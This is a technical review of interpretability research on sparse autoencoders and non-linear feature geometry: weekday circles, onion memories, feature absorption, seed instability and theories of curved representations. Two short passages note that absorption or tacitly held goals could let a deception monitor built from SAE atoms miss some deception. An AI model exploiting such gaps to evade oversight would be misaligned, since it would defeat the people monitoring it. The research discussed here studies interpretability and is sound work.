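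They also tried the plane from the SAE clusters. To score each intervention, they subtracted the model's raw score for the new answer from its raw score for the original, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted circle reached −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied the same two layer-8 planes at layer 6, the fitted circle had no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still reached −2.32. The SAE plane was more robust, which favours SAEs even though people often cite the paper against them.

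In a last experiment, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points all over the plane, both inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They took this as a sign that the model uses the plane as one two-dimensional representation. But the result doesn't rule out seven separate directions, because later layers could compare the point with one direction per day and select the best match, which would also depend only on the angle.

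The interventions also do not show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the circle at the day's name in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model adds the day and the duration as ordinary base-10 numbers and then converts the sum into a day.

### One-dimensional and linear are different claims

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear" after a discussion about what "linear" should mean. Chris Olah contributed to that discussion in Anthropic's July 2024 update, where he distinguished one-dimensionality from addition and scaling.

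A circular feature contradicts the claim that features are one-dimensional. Whether it follows the rules of addition and scaling depends on the details, because those rules allow only certain shapes.

Scaling the circle by intensity turns it into a cone that narrows to a point at zero intensity. Any change of meaning, such as from Tuesday to Wednesday, must then be a change of angle. The cone that GPT-2 forms for weekdays fits this description.

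Addition requires that a model can add a weekday to the rest of the activation without garbling either. It can do this if the plane of the circle is almost perpendicular to the other features, though Olah notes that this is not strictly necessary.

Most of the older evidence for linear representations still holds under this change of definition. Researchers typically trained a probe to detect one fixed meaning, or added one fixed vector to steer the model. A fixed meaning such as "Tuesday" has a single direction, even if Tuesday is one point on a circle. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction, and now describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a small flat subspace.

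### A memory that works by size

A representation that breaks the scaling rule would be a more serious problem, and an example appeared in August 2024. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens. GRUs are an older design that reads one token at a time and must keep everything it remembers in a single vector.

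The obvious linear solution gives each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest networks did something else. They gave each token one direction, whatever its position, and recorded the position by the length of the vector. Suppose the length shrinks tenfold at each step. The sequence "b, a, c" then becomes

$$h = e_b + 0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_c,$$

where $e_a$, $e_b$ and $e_c$ are the directions for the three tokens. The largest term dominates, so the network outputs "b". It then receives "b" back as input and subtracts it, which leaves $0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_c$. Now "a" dominates, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

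The vector $h$ is still a sum, but scaling no longer represents intensity. Under Olah's rule, $0.1\,e_a$ would mean a weak "a", whereas here it means an "a" in second place.

To find out which solution each network had learned, Csordás and colleagues tried to change tokens in its memory and counted how often it then repeated the altered sequence. They assumed a subspace for each position in the "position" row, a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens in the "pair" row, and a scale for each position in the "onion" row.

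| Intervention | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks got at least 95% of sequences correct, so the zeros in the first two rows are failures of the explanation. When the researchers removed the position-dependent scale from the onion intervention, its accuracy in the 64-dimensional network fell to 21%. Probes trained to read the whole sequence at once also failed on that network, even when they were non-linear, and only probes that peeled off one token at a time succeeded.

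Limited space is a plausible reason for the difference. A separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, which is a lot for a 64-dimensional vector, while the onion needs only 30.

The onion intervention also works in the largest networks, although they demonstrably have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the scales can imitate the way these networks close off parts of their memory one after another. A successful intervention can therefore be consistent with more than one account of how a network stores information, and the same caution applies to the weekday circle.

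It is unclear how much the onion representation matters for language models. It suits a memory that the network reads out in a fixed order, but it doesn't let the network look up the fifth item directly. Csordás and colleagues did not test any large language models, but they argue that these models also have to fit an enormous number of features into limited space, and so could be under the same pressure.

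### Two arguments about what a list of atoms leaves out

Csordás and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, and credit the distinction to a 2024 essay by Smith. Many examples support the weak version, which holds that networks represent some concepts as directions. They offer their counterexample against the strong version, which holds that networks represent every concept this way. More examples of concepts represented as directions do little to establish the strong version.

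People who rely on the strong version usually also assume that each atom has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both assumptions were true, a long enough list of atoms would completely describe the model, and one could check the model for dangerous concepts by reading the list.

Some reasons to doubt this don't depend on circles or onions. A program may need a counter for how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a clear function, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so examples of text on which it is active would not explain it. A longer list can also be a worse description. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six atoms are enough, but a larger dictionary could have an atom for each of the nine combinations, which would hide the fact that the model combines colours with shapes.

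The deeper concern is that a system may know things that are not explicitly represented anywhere inside it. A chess program may choose one move because a search through thousands of continuations scored it slightly higher. The program then "knows" that the move is better, but it may not represent the reason anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If a model's goals were tacit in this way, no dictionary, however good, would contain a "goal" atom.

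Defenders of the strong version can reply that the hypothesis could be true even if many of the atoms make no sense to humans, and that existing methods can't easily distinguish this case from one in which the hypothesis is false. They can also reply that tacit knowledge is compatible with a good deal of explicit representation, so SAEs can still find things worth knowing even if they can't guarantee that nothing is missing. The most constructive reply is to make the hypothesis precise enough to be falsified, as Peng and colleagues tried to do two years later.

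The other argument assumes the list of atoms is correct and concerns their positions. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and has a flawless description for each of its 100 million atoms. Someone with only the descriptions could build a copy of the activation space by giving each atom a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, the copy should be about as good as the original.

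The weekdays are in calendar order in the original activation space, but not in a copy built only from descriptions of the SAE's atoms. Including the decoder matrix with the descriptions would restore the order, but it would not count as an explanation, because nobody understands what the matrix contains. Two-dimensional maps of SAE atoms also show related atoms next to each other, in patterns that random placement would not produce. Apollo Research suspects that such structure is everywhere, and that researchers noticed circles first because they fit in a two-dimensional plot and were already familiar from work on modular addition.

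The post also suggests that SAEs might work well even if the model does not compute with atoms. Suppose sentences were points in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning. Sentences about boats would form a cluster, and so would sentences about blue things. A clustering algorithm would find both, and people could easily interpret them, even though the clusters are only a consequence of how the space is organised.

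The post allows that the explanation might also include the correlations between features. The main objection, from a later reviewer who otherwise agreed with the post, is that this concedes nearly the whole argument, because a full set of correlations almost determines where the atoms lie. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2022 that correlations distort the regular arrangements in their toy model, though they said they were far from a general theory. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that twelve correlated month features with one direction each can form a circle.

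The objection is right about where the information could come from. But it is less convincing as an explanation a person could understand, because 100 million atoms have about five quadrillion pairwise correlations.

### What a circle in a projection can prove

If single directions can form a circle, the circle in Engels and colleagues' plots doesn't by itself prove that the weekday representation is irreducible. A simple calculation shows how wrong the test can be.

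Give each weekday its own perpendicular direction, so that the days are $(1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0,0,0,0)$ and so on. By the definition, this is a clear mixture. In the full space, the band around zero on Monday's axis contains six of the seven days, so the mixture index is 86%. Now project the days onto the plane spanned by

$$u_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}, \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6.$$

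The result is a perfect heptagon with its corners in calendar order. No band of the permitted width contains more than two corners, so the mixture index falls to 29%, compared with about 22% for an evenly filled circle. So judged by this projection alone, seven separate features look almost like one irreducible feature.

The projection onto the plane keeps only a third of the variance between the seven perpendicular days, whereas it would keep all of it if the days lay on a flat circle. Engels and colleagues computed their indices only in planes, so the scores don't reflect anything outside them. Olah had also warned that what looks like noise outside the main plane may be part of the representation, because neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel and a model that needs to tell them apart may bend the curve into further dimensions.

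The order of the days around the circle is better evidence than the circle itself. Ignoring rotations and reflections, seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders. If the days were exactly perpendicular, no order would be more likely than another. Since PCA returned the calendar order, neighbouring days must be closer together than distant ones. This rules out seven unrelated directions, but the days could still be seven directions that are related to one another.

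The definition has a problem with separate points even without any projection. A line through two corners of a heptagon contains exactly two of the seven points, so seven exact points in a plane are strictly a mixture. The weekdays count as irreducible only under the softer index, so it matters whether the model uses the space between the days. The shift that phrases like "very late on Monday" produce is relevant because, as Engels and colleagues note, a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index.

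Both indices also depend on the text that researchers feed to the model. Latitude and longitude are the standard example of a separable feature, but they are not independent for the places that people write about. At 150 degrees west, for example, there is Alaska, Tahiti and a lot of ocean, so knowing the longitude narrows down the likely latitudes. The indices can also make an irreducible feature look separable. If a two-dimensional feature has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, some rotation always makes its coordinates independent, so it counts as two features even if the model only ever uses them together. Small samples add a bias too, because a few hundred points spread over 1,600 grid cells will seem to show some dependence even where there is none.

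Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and in an appendix they consider one based on computation. Roughly, a subspace would be reducible if one could split it in two, run each part through the rest of the model separately, add the outputs, and get the same result. They decided against this definition because it works only for a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search a whole dictionary without deciding in advance what to look for.

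## Unstable and splitting features, and two explanations of them, 2023–2025

If SAEs recover the features that a network uses, their results should depend mainly on the network. A larger dictionary should keep the atoms of a smaller one and add to them, two training runs should produce matching dictionaries, and atoms should be good at detecting and changing the concepts they are named after. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers found that none of these expectations fully held. Some blamed badly chosen training settings, while others argued that the design of SAEs makes assumptions that activations don't satisfy.

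### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues compared their dictionaries of different sizes and noticed *feature splitting*, which Matryoshka SAEs later aimed to reduce. For example, an atom for mathematics in a small dictionary might split into separate atoms for algebra and geometry in a larger one.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting by testing how well SAE atoms predict a token's first letter. They used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B from the public collection Gemma Scope. For each letter, they trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the best atom, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding an atom raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) In one SAE, the letter L was split into two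 atoms, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". Splits were more common when fewer atoms were active per token.

This kind of split is fairly harmless, because both atoms are easy to find and understand. But it raises the question of which dictionary size is right. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that none is. Inserting atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one sometimes improved the smaller one, so the smaller one had missed something. Training a second SAE on the larger one's atoms often broke them down into combinations of atoms from a smaller dictionary, so the larger one's atoms were not elementary. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, an "Einstein" atom broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

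The spelling task also exposed a more serious problem. One atom in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". The model can spell "short", and a probe on the full activation detected the S. An atom for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction by only 0.12, about a fifth as much as the main atom's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Deleting this atom's activity made the model worse at naming the first letter, but no longer had much effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the atom. They call this *absorption*, because the narrow atom has absorbed part of the broad atom's function.

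Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", where both are unit vectors and perpendicular to each other. The activation at "short" is $p + c$. If the SAE has one atom for each direction, both atoms are active at strength 1 and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A single atom along $p + c$ reconstructs the same activation perfectly at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can lower its penalty by using this single atom every time and leaving the "starts with S" atom inactive.

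In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Every feature was a single direction, so absorption is not evidence that features are curved.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wide and very sparse dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main atoms are completely inactive and one other atom clearly dominates. Absorption is a problem for monitoring because an atom that seems to track deception could be inactive on some kinds of deception, and looking at the examples that activate it would not reveal the gap.

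### Different atoms from different seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers that depend on a *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 atoms and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The atoms of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their atoms. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the atoms were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

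About 35% of an SAE's atoms had no match even when it was compared with eight other SAEs. These unmatched atoms were harder to describe on average, but many were easy to understand. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE is therefore likely to miss interpretable atoms that another seed would have produced.

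Agreement was higher for older SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and more active atoms per token. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activation space and should not be taken as a full list of the features the model uses.

### Probing and steering

An unstable dictionary could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they selected the atoms whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on up to 128 of them. They compared this probe with five standard methods that used the full activation of Gemma 2 9B.

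They simulated a practitioner who chooses a method using validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results on new data. Simply counting how often the best of many SAE probes won would have favored SAEs, since with enough attempts one of them will win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

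SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the training set had as few as two examples, when one class was rare, or when up to half of the examples had random wrong labels. SAEs were expected to have more of an advantage in these conditions, because a short list of meaningful atoms leaves less room for overfitting. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One atom detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The atom was inactive on the French phrase, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge atom in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds in several languages.

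Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar at first. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they pooled over all tokens. That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all tokens. Another encouraging result came from a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single atom for ungrammatical text beat logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

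*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatically generated labels of the SAE atoms, so the SAE nominally had an atom for each one. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on three criteria, which were whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

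| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE atom with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE atom chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is about the simplest method possible. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. This beat the labelled SAE atoms at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, and the detection scores support that explanation. Using labelled examples to choose the atom raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable atom often existed under a different label. But it did not improve steering.

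Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected atoms more carefully. They matched atoms to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches per site, and chose the steering strength separately for each. On several sites, the atoms scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The comparison somewhat favors the atoms, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts and the new tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The result is good evidence that SAEs contain some atoms that steer well, but it provides little evidence about how well the typical atom steers.

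### A wrong sparsity setting

The first explanation is that many SAEs have the wrong *L0*, the average number of active atoms per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low makes the atoms themselves worse. Researchers usually treat L0 instead as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one.

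They built toy data from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. One feature tended to occur with the other four. With an L0 of 2, an SAE learned all five features exactly. They then started an SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It drifted away, and the atoms for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, their atoms picked up a negative component of its direction.

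As a simplified example, suppose a leash appears in 10% of all texts but in half of the texts about dogs, and the SAE has room for a dog atom but not a leash atom. The SAE's constant offset can supply the average amount of leash, 0.1. On texts about dogs, the true amount is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a pure dog atom leaves an average squared error of 0.41. Adding 0.4 of the leash direction to the dog atom raises the guess to 0.5 and reduces the error to 0.25. If parliament also appears in 10% of texts but never with dogs, the best dog atom includes −0.1 of parliament to cancel the offset. These changes improve the reconstruction, but the atom no longer represents only dogs.

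In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore rank below the SAE on a plot of reconstruction error against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training moves away from it.

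Too high an L0 also mixes features, but it left many atoms intact, whereas too low an L0 affected every atom. SAEs that began with too low an L0 kept many wrong atoms even after it was raised to the right value, while those that began too high recovered the true features once it was lowered.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a proxy. Atoms that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions, so the average overlap between atoms should be lowest near the correct L0. In the toy model, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes on the atoms also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. For one of the Gemma layers, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the proxy is better at ruling out values that are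 clearly too low than at finding the best one.

### Assumptions built into the encoder

The second explanation is that some concepts have shapes that a given SAE cannot isolate at any setting. Hindupur and colleagues make this precise by writing an SAE as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{W,\,b,\,D}\ \sum_x \lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z) \quad \text{where} \quad z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - (xW + b) \rVert^2$$

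The outer problem is the usual trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a sparsity penalty $R$. Classical dictionary learning may use any code $z$ that does well on this trade-off, whereas an SAE may use only the code its encoder produces. The inner problem describes how the encoder computes $xW + b$ and then finds the nearest point in a set $S$ of permitted codes.

Designs differ in their choice of $S$. If $xW + b$ is $(3, -1, 0.5)$, ReLU returns the nearest point without negative entries, $(3, 0, 0.5)$. TopK with one active atom returns $(3, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU can't be written as a single projection, but Hindupur and colleagues write it as ReLU combined with an on/off step that is also a projection.

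This determines where in activation space an atom can be active, a region they call its *receptive field*. An atom can represent one concept cleanly only if its receptive field contains that concept and nothing else.

| Design | Region where an atom is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat cut separates each concept from all others |
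| TopK | A union of pyramids with their tips at one point | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same dimension |
| SpaDE | A local region around a reference point | Concepts are some distance apart |

With ReLU, an atom is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so the activations that make it active all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie on a line at −3, 1 and 3, an atom can be active for only the concept at 3, but any atom that is active for the concept at 1 is also active for one of its neighbours.

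Hindupur and colleagues cite the circle of weekdays as a case where straight cuts fail, but whether they fail depends on how much the strength of the representation, its distance from the centre, varies. If every day has the same strength, a straight cut can separate any day from the rest. If the strength varies from 0.5 to 1, the point halfway between a strong Monday and a strong Wednesday lies at 0.62 in the direction of Tuesday, where a weaker Tuesday could also lie. No straight cut can then separate Tuesday from the other two days, but a TopK atom could, because the days still differ in angle.

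They tested these predictions on clusters of points that stood in for concepts. In a two-dimensional dataset, a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not those nearer the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one, at any level of sparsity. TopK atoms scored moderately on both.

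Another dataset had five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters. TopK used the same number for every cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once that number exceeded the cluster's dimension. A number of atoms that suits the 6-dimensional cluster is therefore far too low for the 126-dimensional one.

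Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both problems. It compares an activation with a set of learned reference points (prototypes) and gives positive weight only to nearby ones, and the weights add up to 1. For prototypes at squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, with the scaling factor set to 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active atoms can vary, and each atom represents a location. According to Bhalla and colleagues, a standard SAE's reconstructions lie in a cone that extends outwards without limit, while those of a point-based method lie in a bounded shape whose corners are among those points.

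SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE also had atoms that identified parts of speech perfectly. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower there, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE's best atoms matched image classes more closely than those of the other designs, with perfect scores for a few classes such as French horns and petrol pumps.

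These experiments show clearly that different designs miss different concepts. They are weaker evidence about language models in general, because they used mutually exclusive concepts, with each point belonging to one cluster and each word to one part of speech. An activation in a language model usually combines many concepts, and it is unclear whether weights that add up to 1 would describe such a mixture well. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge the focus on exclusive concepts and do not claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose.

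### What each explanation predicts

If bad tuning is the main problem, correcting L0 should separate the mixed atoms, make SAEs trained from different seeds more similar, and improve probing and steering. If the SAE's assumptions are wrong, correcting L0 should mostly change which concepts the SAE misses, because no single L0 suits concepts of different shapes and dimensions.

The probing results partly support the tuning explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 produced better probes, so they used the highest L0 available for each dictionary size, but the SAE probes still did worse than the baselines. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, probing performance trended slightly upward, but the trend was not statistically significant. A defender of the tuning explanation could argue that even the highest available L0 was too low.

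Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed atoms help explain the disappointing steering results, since pushing along such an atom activates combinations of features that otherwise never occur in the model. But Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with an L0 of only about 10 in their main experiments, and they found that sparsity made little difference. If a low L0 made most atoms useless for steering, these SAEs should have been among the worst, although choosing the 50 best matches could have hidden much of the effect.

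The seed experiments also fit the tuning explanation poorly. Allowing more active atoms reduced the agreement between seeds, which tuning can explain only if those SAEs were already above the correct L0. Absorption did become rarer at higher L0, but Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting sparsity or dictionary size can remove it.

One observation fits both explanations. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some atoms seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too low for some atoms and too high for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each atom, performed much better at high L0 than BatchTopK, which has one threshold for all. This looks like a tuning problem, but it would also be expected if a single setting were applied to concepts that require different ones.

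Increasing the dictionary size should distinguish the two explanations more clearly. If features are single directions and L0 is right, a larger dictionary should keep the common features and add rarer ones, so runs with different seeds should still agree on the common ones. If some features are curves or regions, a larger dictionary can keep cutting them into smaller pieces, and where it cuts is partly arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that runs with different seeds may turn the same non-linear features into directions in different ways. Later work on tiling develops this idea.

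Agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, which favours the second explanation. But the larger SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens as the smaller ones, and longer training increased agreement, so the larger SAEs may only have been less fully trained. Splitting is also ambiguous evidence, because nobody had shown that it continues indefinitely. Peng and colleagues later reported that broad features lost to splitting can return in very large SAEs.

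## Why training produces curved representations, 2025–2026

We would expect splitting and unstable atoms if some features are curves, but they don't explain why a network would learn curves. Since 2025, several groups have proposed theories to explain this. The theories predict particular shapes, which researchers can compare with those in trained models.

### A feature as a space with distances

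Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a *metric space*, which is a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. "Is in Arabic" has a single value, either present or absent. Hue is a circle, with angles as distances. The years of the twentieth century form an interval. An activation is then

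$$x = \sum_{f \in S} \rho_f\, \phi_f(z_f),$$

where $S$ is the set of features present, $\rho_f$ is a feature's strength, $z_f$ is its value, and $\phi_f$ turns the value into a direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature always has the same direction. Here the direction moves as the value changes, and strength affects only the length, as in GPT-2's cone of weekdays.

Their weaker hypothesis is that $\phi_f$ is continuous and never gives two values the same direction. A circle must then become a closed loop and an interval a curve with two ends, but both can stretch and bend freely. The stronger hypothesis concerns cosine similarity, which for directions is simply the dot product. For nearby values, it should be a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between them. Since $g(0) = 1$, a short step along the curve has squared length

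$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Every short step along the curve is therefore the same multiple of the corresponding step in the concept. Longer paths are made of these short steps, so distances along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept even where straight-line distances aren't, as on a coiled tape measure.

To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links as the distance along the curve. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with distances on a calendar circle. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence on distances was weak.

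To study years, Modell and colleagues used the GPT-2 cluster that Engels and colleagues had found. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were too far apart to fit a plain scale. Replacing each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, and picked 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. The result is therefore stronger evidence that some smooth scale fits than that this particular scale is right. They also had to discard most principal components of the text embeddings, although the discarded ones often showed clear structure.

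They also suggest that representations curve because the curvature is useful to the layers that read them. Layers read activations through linear maps, so an arc is enough if a layer only has to recover a value $z$. If it also has to recover $z^2$, $z^3$ and so on, the curve needs more dimensions. In related work, Yocum, Allen and colleagues prove in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* that the geometry of the embedding determines which functions of the concept a linear map can read.

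### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes without assuming that they are useful. They start with word embeddings like Mikolov's, which give each word one fixed vector. Let $r_{ij}$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, divided by how often they would do so by chance. The quantity

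$$M_{ij} = \frac{2(r_{ij} - 1)}{r_{ij} + 1}$$

is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work had shown that training such embeddings roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match $M$. Dot products determine all lengths and angles, so $M$ determines the shape.

Take the four seasons in order, with made-up values of 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

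$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $M$ is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front, so the matrix is *circulant*. PCA depends on its *eigenvectors*, the lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales. Multiplying $M$ by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives $(2, 0, -2, 0)$, and multiplying it by $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ gives $(0, 2, 0, -2)$, so both are eigenvectors with a scaling factor, or *eigenvalue*, of 2. The other two eigenvectors are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which PCA removes by subtracting the mean, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which has an eigenvalue of 0.

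A word's coordinate on a component is its entry in the unit-length eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. This puts spring at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, and the only input was how often pairs of words occur together.

The same argument works for twelve months. Suppose $M_{jk}$ depends only on the gap $d$ between months $j$ and $k$ around the calendar, and call its value $c(d)$. Multiplying $M$ by the wave $\cos(2\pi nk/12)$ gives, for month $j$,

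$$\sum_d c(d) \cos\frac{2\pi n(j+d)}{12} = \left[\sum_d c(d) \cos\frac{2\pi nd}{12}\right] \cos\frac{2\pi nj}{12}.$$

Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but they cancel because a gap of $d$ months forwards counts the same as a gap of $d$ months backwards. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue $\lambda_n$. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Plotting the two waves with $n = 1$ against each other places month $j$ at

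$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1}{6}} \left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right),$$

which is a circle. The wave and its partner have equal eigenvalues, so it can't be an ellipse.

PCA shows this circle first only if $\lambda_1$ is the largest of the remaining eigenvalues. That depends on how $c(d)$ falls as months get further apart. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, and for an exponential the eigenvalues decrease steadily with $n$:

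$$\lambda_n \propto \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}$$

This is the limit for many closely spaced points, and $\sigma$ sets how slowly the exponential falls. The faster waves are smaller but don't vanish. Adding one wave with $n = 2$ to the circle bends it into a saddle, like the edge of a Pringle. Earlier researchers had seen this shape in three-dimensional plots of the months. All the waves together can spread the loop over eleven dimensions.

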